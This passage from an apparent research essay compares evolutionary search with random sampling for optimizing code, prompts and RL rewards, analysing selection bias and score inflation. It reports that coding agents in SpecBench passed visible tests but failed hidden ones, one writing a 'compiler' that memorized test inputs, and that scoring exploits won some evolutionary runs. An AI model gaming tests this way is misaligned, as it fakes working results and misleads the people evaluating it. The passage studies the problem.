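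*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of longer searches on 30 large programming tasks. The coding agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. More search steps didn't close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may come from genuine attempts whose parts don't work together.

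### Which side gains more from luck and exploits

Noise and scoring exploits also inflate the results of best-of-n and random search, so finding them in an evolutionary result isn't by itself evidence that sampling is better. Matching tokens can increase sampling's selection bias. If sampling gets 1,200 candidates from the tokens evolution uses for 200 proposals, the inflation in its best score is about 20% larger than in evolution's, assuming equal noise and equally varied candidates.

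In a loop, luck can build up over several rounds, because if a prompt wins by happening to suit the validation questions, a rewrite of it will probably suit them too. Hu and Tang's results with GEPA suggest that this happens. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's gain was overstated by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what their formula predicted from the number of candidates and the noise. They note that selection on the validation set had already shaped GEPA's candidates.

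MIPROv2's gain was overstated by only 5.5 and 6.6 points on the same tasks. MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed set of instructions and ran 24 trials, while GEPA's pool grew to 91 programs. The larger pool alone should increase the overstatement by only about a quarter, but GEPA's candidates may also have varied more, which would increase it further.

The most direct comparison is in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), which searched, without a language model, for rewards that help a reinforcement learning agent solve small grid puzzles. Random search and CMA-ES, which moves its guesses towards those that scored well, each tried 120 rewards with the same number of training runs. When Metoyer re-tested the top three rewards from each method, all three from CMA-ES scored lower than before and all three from random search scored higher, so random search overtook CMA-ES.

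Selection bias can't explain why random search's finalists improved, and the finalists from the two searches were re-tested with different random seeds. A later test used the same 20 new seeds for the reward chosen from each search. On the two puzzles used in the search, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.59 for the CMA-ES reward and from 0.61 to 0.58 for the random-search reward. CMA-ES's lead almost disappeared, but each search was run only once.

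Exploits also helped evolution more than sampling in the transaction-scheduling task. EvoX's winners were all valid and its ratio didn't change, so the audit can't have lowered sampling's score much. But this difference may be due to chance. Exploits had the top score in 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs, which made 24,000 proposals in total. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would contain about one exploit, and could easily contain none.
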